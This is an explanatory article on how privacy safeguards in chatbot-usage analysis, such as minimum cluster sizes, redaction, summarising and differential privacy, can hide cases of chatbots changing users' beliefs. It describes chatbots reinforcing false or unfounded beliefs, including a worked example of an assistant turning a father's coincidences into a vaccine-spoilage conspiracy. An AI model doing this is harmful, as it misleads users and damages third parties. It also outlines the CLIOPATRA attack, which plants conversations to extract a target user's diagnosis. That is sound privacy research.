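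Foote and colleagues then compared each participant's public comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. On average, people assigned a chatbot did not become significantly less toxic than the control group, and moderators did not remove significantly fewer of their comments. Whether someone had reflected during the conversation did not meaningfully predict how their behaviour changed either.

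The experiment cannot rule out a small effect. If the 340 participants without a conversation were all in the control group, the smallest effect detectable by comparing all participants would be about 0.19 standard deviations, and the separate comparisons for each round would be less sensitive. Those who reflected may also have had little room to improve, because people with a worse prior record were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. Conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side. The researchers did not measure beliefs, so some participants may have sincerely changed their minds but behaved as before.

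Sharma and colleagues regard their rates of actualised distortion in Claude conversations as a probable lower bound, because silent changes go uncounted. That is plausible for action distortion, which requires users to report both an action and regret, but less certain for reality distortion, where a firm statement of belief can be enough. Some of those 720 or so users may have dropped the belief within a week, and the researchers could not check because they had only one transcript for each conversation.

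## Minimum cluster sizes and the patterns they remove

An analyst will learn of a change of mind, even one clearly recorded in a transcript, only if the sample contains enough similar conversations. Clio withholds any cluster below its aggregation threshold, which counts both conversations and accounts. This is called **suppression**. Anthropic applies the same kind of rule to single cells in a table of results, such as the cell for relationship advice in Spanish in one week.

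If a cluster needs only 50 conversations, one engineer with 60 conversations about the same unreleased product could form a cluster alone, and its description would reveal that engineer's work. Also requiring a minimum number of accounts prevents this, unless the engineer has enough accounts to meet that minimum.

The rule comes from **k-anonymity**, a standard for releasing data that the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney described in 2002. A table is k-anonymous if every row matches at least k − 1 other rows on all the details an outsider might already know, such as age, sex and postcode. (This k is unrelated to the number of clusters in k-means.) If k is 5, someone who looks up a neighbour in a table of hospital records will find at least five rows that fit. They can still learn the neighbour's diagnosis if every matching row lists the same one.

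Tamkin and colleagues note that k-anonymity, like differential privacy, is hard to apply to Clio's free text. A table has fixed columns that people can match on, but a cluster description could mention anything. If it mentions a detail from only one of 50 conversations, the other 49 don't hide the person who wrote it. So Clio requires a minimum number of people, as k-anonymity does, but this doesn't provide k-anonymity's privacy guarantee.

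### Which minimums are public

Anthropic usually describes its thresholds without numbers, as in the phrase "a meaningful diversity of users" on its help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) give the most specific figures in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, a study of how people and businesses use Claude. For one part of it, they analysed a million conversations from one week in August 2025. To appear in the results, a country, or a task within a country, needed at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. A cluster of similar requests needed at least 500 conversations (0.05% of the sample) from at least 250 accounts.

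Appel and colleagues also left countries with fewer than 200 conversations out of several charts, in this case because the estimates were too uncertain to be useful rather than to protect privacy.

OpenAI publishes results only when they combine data from at least 100 users, according to *CLIOPATRA*. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would "substantially" increase the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies, but it did not give the old or new values.

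### How common a pattern has to be

Suppose a company sets the minimum at 50 conversations and analyses a sample of one million. Suppose also that in one conversation out of every 100,000, a user becomes convinced that a supplement can replace a prescribed drug. The sample will contain about 10 such conversations, and the chance of it containing 50 or more is practically zero. Even if all 10 form a cluster of their own, the company will withhold it. The forty magnesium users, with one conversation each, would fall short of 50 even if the company analysed every conversation on its service.

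A pattern that produces 50 conversations on average is still not common enough to appear reliably, because sampling error will push the count below 50 almost half the time. Counts of rare events in a random sample closely follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For a 95% chance of reaching a minimum of m conversations, the expected number must be approximately

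m + 1.64√m.

For a minimum of 50, that is about 62 conversations, or 6.2 per 100,000. The table repeats this calculation for the minimums Appel and colleagues used. Its last column assumes a sample of 250,000, the size of the studies outside researchers ran on Claude data in spring 2026.

| Minimum number of conversations | Expected number needed | Rate needed in a sample of 1,000,000 | Rate needed in a sample of 250,000 |
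|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (Appel and colleagues, cells) | 22 | 2.2 per 100,000 | 9 per 100,000 |
| 50 (illustration) | 62 | 6.2 per 100,000 | 25 per 100,000 |
| 500 (Appel and colleagues, request clusters) | 537 | 54 per 100,000 | 215 per 100,000 |

Sharma and colleagues' rate of 0.048% for new or stronger false beliefs would give, on average, about 480 conversations in a sample of a million. Even if all of them were similar enough to form a single request cluster, that cluster would reach a minimum of 500 in only about one sample in five. Sharma and colleagues could count these cases because they had a model rate individual conversations rather than relying on clusters.

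All these figures assume that a pattern's conversations end up in the same cluster, which they may not. Anthropic warns that small differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic across several clusters, and that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. A pattern found in 80 conversations might form one visible cluster in the first run but split into clusters of 45 and 35 in the second, and the threshold would remove both.

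Dividing the results further has the same effect. If the company reports each pattern separately for ten languages, and the conversations divide evenly among them, each language needs its own 62 conversations, for a total of 620. That is 62 per 100,000, ten times the original rate. With only 450 conversations in total, there is a 95% chance that at least one language will reach 50. But on average the analyst would see the pattern in only two or three of the ten languages, and could easily mistake it for something specific to speakers of those languages.

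The account minimum can remove a pattern that appears in many conversations. If the company also requires 25 accounts, a cluster of 60 conversations from six heavy users meets the conversation minimum but is still withheld. It would meet Appel and colleagues' minimum of five accounts for a cell, but not their minimum of 250 for a request cluster. Withholding the cluster makes sense, since six people are easier to recognise than 60. But heavy users have the most exposure to the chatbot, so a slow change in belief may be most likely among them. If each affected person contributed ten conversations to the sample, a request cluster would need 2,500 conversations to reach the 250-account minimum.

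### When a cluster passes but the pattern stays hidden

Besides suppression, a pattern can vanish through **dilution**, in which affected conversations are scattered through large clusters that easily pass the minimum. This happens because Clio usually groups conversations by topic rather than by whether the user was convinced of something.

Suppose that in 100 of the million sampled conversations, the user adopts a false claim. The claims range from diets to tax, so the conversations are spread over 40 clusters of 1,000 conversations each. The company publishes all 40 clusters. Each has an ordinary name, such as "Explain income tax deductions", and contains two or three affected conversations, or about 0.25%. Clio describes a cluster from 50 randomly chosen summaries, so the chance that any one cluster's description draws on an affected conversation is only about 12%.

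A larger sample can prevent suppression but not dilution. In a sample of ten million, a pattern found in one conversation out of 100,000 would produce about 100 cases instead of 10, enough to pass a minimum of 50 if they formed one cluster. In the dilution example, each of the 40 clusters would grow to 10,000 conversations, but only about 25 of those would be affected, so the share would still be 0.25%.

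To find diluted cases, the company could add a facet that asks whether the user adopted a claim, and count the answers within each topic. But this creates many small cells, which brings back the problem of suppression. In January 2026, Anthropic counted over 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common made up 24% of the sampled conversations. In a sample of a million, those ten would average about 24,000 conversations each. At Sharma and colleagues' rate of 0.048%, each would include about 12 users with a new or stronger false belief, so most would fall below even the minimum of 15 for a cell. The other tasks would average about 250 conversations each, with about one such user for every eight tasks.

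The total of 480 would easily pass, so the company could report how often users adopted false beliefs overall, but it could not break that figure down for most tasks. The rate varies between subjects, so a large subject with a high rate could still reach 15.

Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small instead of dropping them, so a published cluster may combine distinct activities. A cluster of 30 conversations about replacing tablets with magnesium might become part of a cluster of 300 about vitamins. Merging keeps the conversations in the totals, but the analyst can no longer tell that the smaller group existed. Anthropic's June 2026 report on the use of Claude at work also combined occupations that had few survey respondents with others that had similar exposure to AI.

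Conversations on several topics add to the dilution, because Clio puts each conversation in a single cluster. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic. If the baker had started by asking about the price of flour, her whole conversation might have ended up in a cluster about running a small business.

### Why the surviving cells are a biased selection

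Companies withhold the smallest cells, which may differ from the others in how often users change their minds. The remaining cells may therefore give a skewed picture. Withholding cells at random would avoid this bias.

Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, generated 3,000 artificial conversations, which a program sorted into 54 clusters. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster removed 22 clusters, or 41%. The remaining 32 held about 93% of the fake email addresses and other identifying details that Mehta had planted at random, so they probably held about 93% of the conversations too. A company with similar results could truthfully say that they cover nearly all conversations, even though two fifths of the clusters are missing.

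The gap matters when small clusters differ from large ones in the effect being measured. For example, a dataset with one conversation per user might have ten large topics with 5,000 conversations each, in which 0.1% of users adopt a false claim, and 1,000 small topics with 40 conversations each, in which 1% do. Overall, 450 of 90,000 users adopt a false claim, or 0.5%. With a minimum cluster size of 50, only the large topics appear, and the published rate is 0.1%. If false claims were more common in the large topics, the published rate would be too high instead. An outsider cannot tell from the published cells alone whether the rate is too high or too low.

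Chance also affects which cells appear. If a pattern produces 45 conversations a week on average and the minimum is again 50, it will appear only in weeks when its count happens to be high, about one in four. The published counts will average about 54, or 19% above the true average.

Growth can look abrupt for the same reason. If a belief's monthly counts are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, the analyst may see nothing for four months and then a cluster of 80. They might blame a model released in the fifth month for a trend that began four months earlier.

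How a company displays withheld values can introduce further errors. Appel and colleagues divided conversations with Claude into two types of automation, where people hand over a task entirely, and three types of augmentation, where they work with Claude more closely. In one chart, they counted a type as 0% whenever privacy rules hid its share.

Suppose a task has 72 conversations. In 30 of them, people hand the task over (automation), and each of the three augmentation types has 14. A minimum of 15 removes all three augmentation counts. The chart would show 42% automation and no augmentation, and the task would be classified as mostly automated, even though 42 of the 72 conversations were augmentation. (In a separate statistical model, Appel and colleagues marked such values as missing.) Readers of a chart of belief changes drawn this way could conclude that nobody had changed their mind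 when the company had only withheld the number.

Researchers who download the data face a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for its fourth Economic Index report, the label "not_classified" covers both data that the company filtered out for privacy and conversations that it could not classify. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the label whether a large "not_classified" share contains many small patterns or just conversations that made little sense.

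### How much privacy the minimums buy

A minimum cluster size offers some protection against people who only read the published results, because it removes clusters that describe one person or a small team, which are the easiest to connect to someone. But readers can sometimes work out a count that the minimum was supposed to hide. If a table shows that 70% of 100 conversations involved low frustration and 29% medium, and the only other category is high, then exactly one conversation involved high frustration. Anthropic gives this example, and considers recovering such a count a privacy harm only if it leads to something worse, such as exposing a fact about an identifiable person.

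A minimum cluster size also does little to protect privacy if the cluster descriptions contain private details. In Mehta's experiment, the summaries quoted examples from the conversations, and 50 of the 52 clusters with planted details revealed at least one. When Mehta combined the minimum of 25 with a program that deletes identifying details, the leaks fell to zero.

Mehta did not test the two safeguards separately, but the deletions probably prevented more leaks than the minimum cluster size did. All 32 clusters that passed the minimum contained planted details. If they were the same clusters as before, at most two had been free of leaks, so at least 30 would have leaked without the deletions. The program's task was easy, because Mehta had set it to look for the kinds of detail that had been planted. Clio redacts its summaries and doesn't quote conversations, so it should leak far less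 often than Mehta's undefended summaries did.

*CLIOPATRA* tests a harder case, in which an outsider plants conversations in the data to learn about a particular user. Researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google released it in March 2026. They added artificial medical conversations, which served as targets, to 1,000 public chatbot conversations and ran their own copy of Clio on the combined set. The attacker knew the target user's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases.

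With Claude models running Clio, the attacker identified the right disease for 39 of 100 targets. A language model guessing from the same facts without Clio's output was right for 22. A more cautious attacker, who named a disease only when the relevant cluster description contained one, did so for 17 targets and was right every time.

The researchers also tested Clio's privacy auditor across four families of models, and it flagged none of the 163 clusters that had revealed a disease.

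These results show that a minimum cluster size can fail, because counting conversations does not establish that they came from unrelated people. This weakness is not specific to language models. In *Research highlight*, a post on a privacy research blog, Ted points out that experts have known for decades that k-anonymity is vulnerable to people who can add their own records.

It is less clear how often such an attack would work against Anthropic's real system. The cautious version succeeded much less often as the dataset grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms instead of one, it revealed the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. But even at 100,000, the attacker was right about every disease they named. Anthropic's studies use 250,000 conversations or more, and the researchers did not test a minimum of 500 conversations from 250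 accounts.

After receiving a report of the problem, Anthropic questioned whether the attack was feasible but acknowledged the overall risk. It said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive content and tighter limits on who can use Clio. In August 2026, Anthropic published a fuller argument, without naming *CLIOPATRA*, that planting conversations was possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. The company announces the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or which question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling and pass automated and human review.

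*CLIOPATRA* disputes that this settles the matter. Anthropic has begun to run studies for outside groups, and someone who knows a study's design in advance, or has a friend who does, would face fewer obstacles. In March, Ted suggested that Clio might not need stronger guarantees in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. That reason is weaker now that Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) has announced the public release of the aggregate data from the first three outside studies.

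Random sampling gives most users considerable protection, even from someone who knows a study's design. If a company samples one conversation in a hundred, a person who mentioned an illness in a single conversation has a 99% chance of not being in the data. This protection doesn't depend on the minimum cluster size, so a company that relies on it could keep its minimums fairly low.

Anthropic nevertheless plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes, because researchers at Imperial College London identified an open-source project from one cluster. Requiring more users per cluster would make it harder to recognise a tool that few people use, but it would also hide more patterns of every other kind. If Anthropic doubled the 2025 minimum for request clusters to 1,000 conversations, a pattern would have to occur in about 105 of every 100,000 conversations, instead of 54, to appear reliably in a sample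 of a million.

The right minimum may also depend on the subject. Anthropic considers it much less serious to narrow a cluster down to twenty people who like swimming than to twenty who want advice on ending a relationship. Mehta likewise recommends higher minimums for mental health and legal advice. Higher minimums for sensitive subjects make sense for privacy, but they would hide more clusters in subjects where influence effects may be most common. Sharma and colleagues found potential for disempowerment far more often in conversations about relationships and health than in those about software.

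## What redaction and summarising leave out

Even when a cluster passes the minimums, its description may not mention that anyone's beliefs changed. That depends largely on what Anthropic tells the language models to include and leave out. Tamkin and colleagues published the instructions that Clio used in 2024, so readers can follow a single conversation through the system.

Suppose a father in a small town asks a chatbot why the Harrow Lane Clinic has twice postponed his daughter's vaccinations. He assumes the clinic has a good reason. Over thirty messages, he mentions that a neighbour saw a broken fridge outside the clinic and a child at his daughter's school fell ill after an injection there. The chatbot treats each detail as evidence that the clinic is using spoiled vaccines. In his last message, the father writes that he is now convinced and has cancelled the appointment.

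### From thirty messages to a few words

Clio's main facet is the user's overall request. Clio prompts the extractor to describe it in English, in at most two sentences, which must not contain proper nouns or identifying details. Clio also supplies the opening words, "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", and the extractor completes the sentence. For the father, it might add "explain why a clinic would postpone childhood vaccinations and whether spoiled vaccines could be the reason".

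This summary is accurate, but it omits the clinic's name, the father's beliefs at the start and end, and the cancelled appointment. Only the name is missing because of redaction. The privacy instructions don't forbid the model from reporting that a user became convinced of something, and one of Anthropic's sample answers mentions that a dishwasher problem took several attempts to solve. The father's change of mind, like the baker's decision to stop her tablets, is missing because Clio's prompt covered only the request.

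Translation can remove a little more information. Turkish verbs, for instance, can mark whether a speaker witnessed something or only heard about it, and a short English summary may lose that distinction.

For this facet, the describer must phrase the cluster's name as an instruction to the chatbot, such as "Brainstorm ideas for a birthday party". This format suits requests but doesn't easily express what people came to believe. The table uses invented wording to show what might remain of the father's conversation at each stage.

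| Stage | What remains | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The whole conversation | Nothing |
| Summary | A clinic postponed vaccinations, and the user asks about spoiled vaccines | The clinic's name, both of the father's beliefs, the cancelled appointment |
| Cluster name | "Answer questions about childhood vaccination appointments and safety" | The suspicion about spoiled vaccines |
| Top-level category | "Provide health information and advice" | Vaccination |

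The auditor would pass this cluster name because it identifies nobody. If the clinic's name had been left in the description, the auditor should have scored it 2 out of 5 for identifying an organisation. One of Anthropic's examples of a 2 is a request for help with a job application to a seafood restaurant in a named town. Clio removes clusters that score below 3, so the analyst would lose every conversation in the cluster, including those unrelated to Harrow Lane.

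Without the clinic's name, the analyst cannot distinguish a local rumour from a general worry. Sixty conversations like the father's might come from sixty parents in one town who all suspect the same clinic, or from sixty towns where one parent each suspects a different clinic. The summaries and the cluster would look the same in both cases, but if the chatbot is strengthening a rumour in one town, the clinic there could lose many of its patients.

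The auditing step is less strict about famous names. Anthropic's instructions give the top score of 5 to a description that mentions Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, presumably because millions of people ask about them. But the extractor's ban on proper nouns has no exception for famous people. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures may keep Clio from finding some important clusters, including discussions of some public figures and organisations.

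Other designs may preserve even less. The pipeline described in *Urania* uses language models to extract keywords, and a list such as "clinic, vaccines, postponement" does not show which way anyone's opinion moved.

### How a minority disappears from a description

Suppose the extractor had done better, and every summary of a conversation like the father's said that the user became convinced. The describer might still never see one. It reads 50 summaries chosen at random from the cluster, so if a share p of the cluster's conversations contain a change of belief, the chance that none of them is among the 50 is

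(1 − p)⁵⁰.

Even if the describer receives some of these summaries, it may not mention them, because Anthropic instructs it to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two. The last column of the table therefore gives the chance that the describer receives no more than two.

| Share of the cluster with a change of belief | Average number among the 50 summaries | Chance of none | Chance of two or fewer |
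|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 60% | 99% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 8% | 54% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5% | 11% |

These figures apply to a large cluster. In a cluster of 100, the describer reads half of the summaries, so it would miss a single affected conversation 50% of the time instead of 60%.

A pattern can also be too common to appear in a cluster's description. Part of the describer's job is to distinguish the cluster from 50 summaries taken from just outside it. If a chatbot makes nearly everyone slightly surer of what they already think, it will do so whether they ask about vaccines or vitamins. The effect would not help tell those two clusters apart, so the describer has little reason to mention it.

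These omissions matter more when researchers use the descriptions as data. Sharma and colleagues grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion into 132 clusters. A model then noted which behaviours each cluster's description mentioned. The researchers used these notes and the cluster sizes to estimate how common each behaviour was. They report that users rarely tested the chatbot's claims against reality. But if one user in ten had done so in every cluster, many descriptions might not have mentioned it, and the estimate would have been too low.

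### What the accuracy tests measured

Clio did well in several tests by Tamkin and colleagues. In one, people read 200 conversations and judged whether Clio's summary of each was accurate. Half were a random sample, and Anthropic's safety software had flagged the other half as potentially harmful. The reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate overall, and 93% of those from the random half. Because that half contained only 100 conversations, the true figure for ordinary use could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

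Most of the errors were omissions of some of the user's requests in long conversations on several topics. If any request was harmful, the model usually kept that one. Slow persuasion also tends to take many messages and may involve no harmful request, so conversations that contain it are among the hardest for the model to summarise well.

The test contained few, if any, changes of belief for the extractor to miss. At Sharma and colleagues' rate of 0.048% for new or stronger false beliefs, the random half had about a 5% chance of including one. A reviewer could also have approved the summary of the father's conversation, since it accurately reports what he asked.

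A larger test covered the pipeline up to and including clustering. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude generate 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, on 20 subjects such as financial planning and theology. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 subjects. It put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

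On a second set of conversations, covering 18 kinds of concerning content such as advice on making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness about such material explains part of the fall, because it affected Clio's work and made the artificial conversations worse. Some of the categories also overlapped. The father's conversation could reasonably go under either "fringe conspiracy theories" or "pseudoscientific health practices", but the test would count one of these as an error.

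Both scores measure whether Clio recovers the subject of a conversation. If each artificial conversation had a second version that differed only in whether the user ended up convinced, both versions would belong under the same subject, so a system that gave them identical summaries could still score 100%. To test whether Clio's output preserves belief shifts, researchers would need to build such pairs and check whether someone who sees only that output can tell them apart.

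Tamkin and colleagues also reviewed 5,904 assignments of real conversations to clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there, and 99% of the cluster names from random conversations were accurate. A name such as "Answer questions about childhood vaccination appointments and safety" would also be accurate, but it would not show whether the answers influenced users' views.

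### Asking about influence directly

Adding a facet for whether the user became more convinced of a claim would avoid many of these losses. A model would read the whole transcript, including the clinic's name and the father's last message, and answer "yes", "no" or "unclear". The company could count these answers before summarising or redacting any text. A one-word answer contains no names to remove, and Tamkin and colleagues left out the privacy instructions when they asked for a safety score from 1 to 5 instead of a written answer.

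Sharma and colleagues counted new and stronger false beliefs this way. They also clustered descriptions of behaviour instead of users' requests. One cluster describes users whose initial suspicions grew into increasingly elaborate stories of persecution. Another covers about 50 cases in which people adopted false beliefs, and mentions that some of them cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships.

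The direction of a change can survive summarising and clustering if the question covers it. The subject of the belief survives less well. The cluster of about 50 cases combines beliefs about police surveillance, property fraud, aliens and dead people who are secretly alive, so a reader learns that people changed their minds but not whether any one claim was spreading. A better question would not recover the clinic's name, because the company deliberately removes names.

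A direct question also works only if someone thinks to ask it. Anthropic built Clio partly to find patterns that nobody had anticipated, and using a facet about influence gives up some of that advantage. Sharma and colleagues tried to get around this by first having a model summarise anything in a set of conversations that seemed relevant to users' empowerment. They clustered the results and used them to help decide which questions to ask. But they still had to choose empowerment as the subject of this open-ended search.

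A study can also examine something related to influence without measuring influence itself. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used Claude models to list the values that Claude and its users expressed in 308,210 conversations. To protect users' privacy, the researchers listed a user's values only if the user stated them outright, but they also inferred Claude's values from its responses. They found at least one value for Claude in 98.6% of conversations and at least one for the user in 45.1%.

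Human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time. But an accurate list for a whole conversation does not show who expressed a value first. Huang and colleagues found that Claude often responded to a positive value, such as authenticity, by expressing the same value. If a user had instead picked up the value from Claude, it would still appear in both the user's list and Claude's. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed separate lists for the beginning and end of each conversation.

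Finally, the model's answer to a direct question may be wrong. Sharma and colleagues used the model to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them. Among the 539 conversations in the resulting clusters, the second most common type was the reverse, with users making Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant. They also noticed that ratings sometimes contradicted the written summaries, and that the cluster summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts.

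The father's case is harder because, under Sharma and colleagues' rules, a change counts as reality distortion only if the new belief is false or unfounded. His statement that he is now convinced is the kind of evidence they were looking for, but the model cannot inspect the clinic's fridge. It should answer "yes" if it classifies the belief as unfounded because a few coincidences are no basis for it, and "unknown" if it classifies the belief as possibly true. A facet that measured only whether he had become more convinced would avoid this difficulty, but it would also count people who had learned something true.

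The checks on these answers were better suited to finding false alarms than missed cases. Sharma and colleagues tested their instructions on a handful of known cases, then reasoned that if the model were prone to false alarms, they would have seen many when they searched the larger dataset. This is some reassurance that most of the cases they counted are real, which matters because false alarms can outnumber the real cases of something rare even when their rate is low. It doesn't show how many cases like the father's the model missed. To estimate that, someone would have to read many of the conversations the model marked "no" or "unknown", and Clio is designed so that people don't have to read them.

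## How much noise differential privacy adds

Redaction fails if a language model doesn't follow its instructions, and minimum cluster sizes fail if an attacker plants conversations. **Differential privacy** guards against both by adding enough random noise that the results would be much the same with or without any one record. Hiding one person among thousands takes little noise, so the answer to one planned question about belief loses almost no accuracy. But the noise grows when a company asks many questions, publishes repeatedly or includes people with many conversations, and it can then hide changes in belief as well as individuals.

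### The guarantee

Suppose two datasets, D and D′, are identical except that one contains an extra record, such as the baker's conversation about magnesium. Let M be an analysis with some randomness in it. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

The baker's record can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ. ε is the **privacy budget**, and a smaller budget means more privacy and more noise. At ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.105, so the record can make a result at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148. δ allows for rare failures of this bound, so companies set it very low, for example at 10⁻⁸.

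Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that the baker's conversation is in the data, or odds of 1 to 9. Leaving δ aside, the published results can raise those odds to at most e^ε to 9. The 10% could rise to 10.9% at ε = 0.1 and to 23% at ε = 1. At ε = 7, as Ted shows in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, it could exceed 99%. These are worst-case limits that hold even for a neighbour who knows every other record in the data, and most neighbours would learn far less.

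### Noise in a count and in an average

The usual way to meet the guarantee for a number is the **Laplace mechanism**. The company works out the most that one record can change the answer, called the sensitivity and written Δ. It then adds a random number x, drawn with probability density

(ε/2Δ) × e^(−ε|x|/Δ).

Noise values near zero are the most likely, and larger ones become exponentially rarer in both directions. One record changes a count by at most 1, so Δ = 1. Suppose the count of people who came to believe in magnesium is 40 with the baker and 39 without her. To publish 45, the company would need to draw noise of 5 with her and 6 without her. The density at 5 is e^ε times the density at 6, which is the largest ratio the guarantee allows.

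The noise in a count has a standard deviation of √2/ε and is within about 3/ε of zero 95% of the time. The published count of the forty magnesium users would usually be between 37 and 43 at ε = 1, between 10 and 70 at ε = 0.1, and between −260 and 340 at ε = 0.01.

Averages need an extra step. If one person's rating could move by any amount, no finite noise would hide it, so the company first **clips** each change to a range from −C to +C. One person can then alter the sum of the changes by at most C. For m people, dividing the noisy sum by m leaves noise in the average with a standard deviation of

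√2 × C/(εm).

(This assumes that m is public. Otherwise the company must spend some of its budget on a noisy count of the people.) The average also has ordinary sampling error, which is s/√m if the changes have a standard deviation of s. Doubling the group halves the noise but reduces the sampling error by only 29%, so in a large enough group the noise hardly matters. With C = 2.5s, the two errors are equal when

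m = 12.5/ε².

| ε | Standard deviation of noise in a count | Group size at which noise equals sampling error in an average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | about 13 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 1,250 |
| 0.01 | 141 | 125,000 |

If 400 people asked about supplements and their beliefs changed with a standard deviation of 20 points, the sampling error of the average change is 1 point. With changes clipped at 50 points, differential privacy at ε = 1 adds only 0.18 points of noise, which raises the total error to 1.02. At ε = 0.1, the noise is 1.8 points and the total error is about 2. At ε = 0.01, the noise alone is nearly 18 points.

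Clipping also distorts the average when a few people change a lot. If 40 of the 400 moved by 80 points and nobody else moved, the true average would be 8 points, but the clipped average would be 5. Lowering the limit would reduce the noise needed but increase this distortion.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that can choose such limits automatically. It aims for the 83rd percentile of people's contributions, estimated privately from a separate part of the data. That works well when most people contribute similar amounts, but it could remove most of an influence effect confined to a minority. Suppose 40 of the 400 people rose by 50 points, while the others moved up or down by no more than 10 and averaged zero. The 83rd percentile would be at most 10 points, so each of the 40 large changes would count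 as 10 points or less, and the average would fall from 5 points to about 1.

### Why many questions cost more than one

Each answer reveals a little about the people in the data. If a company uses the same records to answer one question with a budget of ε₁ and another with a budget of ε₂, the two answers together have a budget of ε₁ + ε₂. This rule is called **basic composition**.

Suppose the company sets a total privacy budget of ε = 1 for its 400 people. If it asks one question, the noise is 0.18 points. If it splits the budget evenly across ten questions, each gets ε = 0.1 and the noise in each answer is 1.8 points. With a hundred questions, the noise is nearly 18 points per question, over five times the net shift of 3.3 points that Shen and colleagues found after everyday advice.

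More refined rules give a lower total privacy loss if a small δ is allowed. With δ = 10⁻⁸, a standard rule called advanced composition would allow each of the hundred questions a budget of about 0.016 instead of 0.01. That reduces the noise from 18 points to about 11, which is still far too much.

Dividing people into separate groups uses no more of the budget. If each conversation is in only one language, a company can publish a count for each of ten languages at ε = 1 and still use only 1 in total, because the baker's record affects only one of the counts. But each count gets its own noise and includes fewer people.

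Each repeated publication adds to the total ε, just as each extra question does. If a company publishes a weekly count at ε = 0.1, the total reaches 5.2 in a year for anyone who uses the chatbot every week. To keep the yearly total to 1, the company would have to publish each count at ε = 0.019, which would add noise with a standard deviation of about 74 people.

Reports that overlap in time have the same problem. Each month, LinkedIn publishes statistics on who is hiring that cover the previous three months, so one person's new job appears in three reports. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* therefore triples LinkedIn's stated budget, to 14.4 for each kind of hiring report.

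LinkedIn also lets marketers query statistics about the people who engage with their posts, at ε = 0.15 per query. If someone asked the same question a hundred times and got fresh noise each time, averaging the answers would reduce the noise to a tenth. LinkedIn prevents this by returning the same noisy answer to the same question all day. It also limits each analyst's queries, but the monthly budget is still ε = 34.9.

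This accounting discourages the kind of browsing Clio was built for. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Differential Privacy*, point out that researchers usually look through small pieces of data before deciding what to measure, whereas differential privacy naturally reveals only what is frequent. They also list searching for outliers as incompatible with differential privacy, and looking for a handful of people with an unusual new belief is a similar task.

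### People with many conversations

All these budgets depend on what counts as one record. **Record-level privacy** protects a single conversation, while **user-level privacy** protects everything one person has written.

If the baker has twelve conversations and each has a budget of ε = 1, removing each one can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e. Removing all twelve can change it by a factor of up to e¹², or about 163,000, so her personal budget is 12. To give every user with up to c conversations a budget of ε, the company must reduce the budget per conversation to ε/c. The noise in a count of conversations then has a standard deviation of √2 × c/ε. For c = 12 and ε = 1, that is about 17 conversations, compared with 1.4 when each conversation has a budget of 1.

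The company also has to enforce the limit by ignoring any conversations beyond the twelfth. If the limit is low, this discards much of what the heaviest users wrote, where a slow change in belief might be visible. Raising the limit keeps more of their conversations but adds noise to everyone's results, including those of people who used the chatbot once.

Counting people instead of conversations avoids this trade-off. In a count of users who adopted a claim, each user can add at most 1, however much they wrote, so the noise stays at √2/ε. The average belief change among the 400 people also used one number per person, so its privacy budget was already user-level. But the company must link each person's conversations to calculate these per-person numbers.

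### A threshold for categories that nobody expected

Adding noise to a count does not hide the category's name. If a table lists "believes that magnesium can replace blood-pressure tablets", a reader learns that at least one user probably believes this, even if the count is noisy. This isn't a problem when the company has fixed the list of categories in advance, because empty categories would also appear. But if the categories come from the conversations themselves, the company needs **private category selection**, which researchers usually call partition selection. The company then publishes a category only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold T.

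The threshold has to be high enough that a category with a single person in it almost never appears. With Laplace noise, the probability that a true count of 1 exceeds T is ½e^(−ε(T − 1)). Setting this equal to δ gives

T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε.

For δ = 10⁻⁸, the threshold is about 19 at ε = 1 and 178 at ε = 0.1. A category whose true count equals the threshold has a 50% chance of appearing. For a 95% chance, it needs about 21 people at ε = 1 and 201 at ε = 0.1. The forty magnesium users would therefore almost certainly not appear at ε = 0.1, but they would almost certainly appear at ε = 1 if all of them were in the data and the system put them in the same category.

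These thresholds are lower than the 500 conversations that Appel and colleagues required for a request cluster, so a formal guarantee does not always hide more than an informal rule. But they assume that each person adds to one category only. If each person can add to c categories, the company must divide both ε and δ among them, and the threshold becomes

1 + c × ln(c/(2δ))/ε.

With five keywords per person, it rises from 19 to about 98 at ε = 1, and from 178 to about 970 at ε = 0.1.

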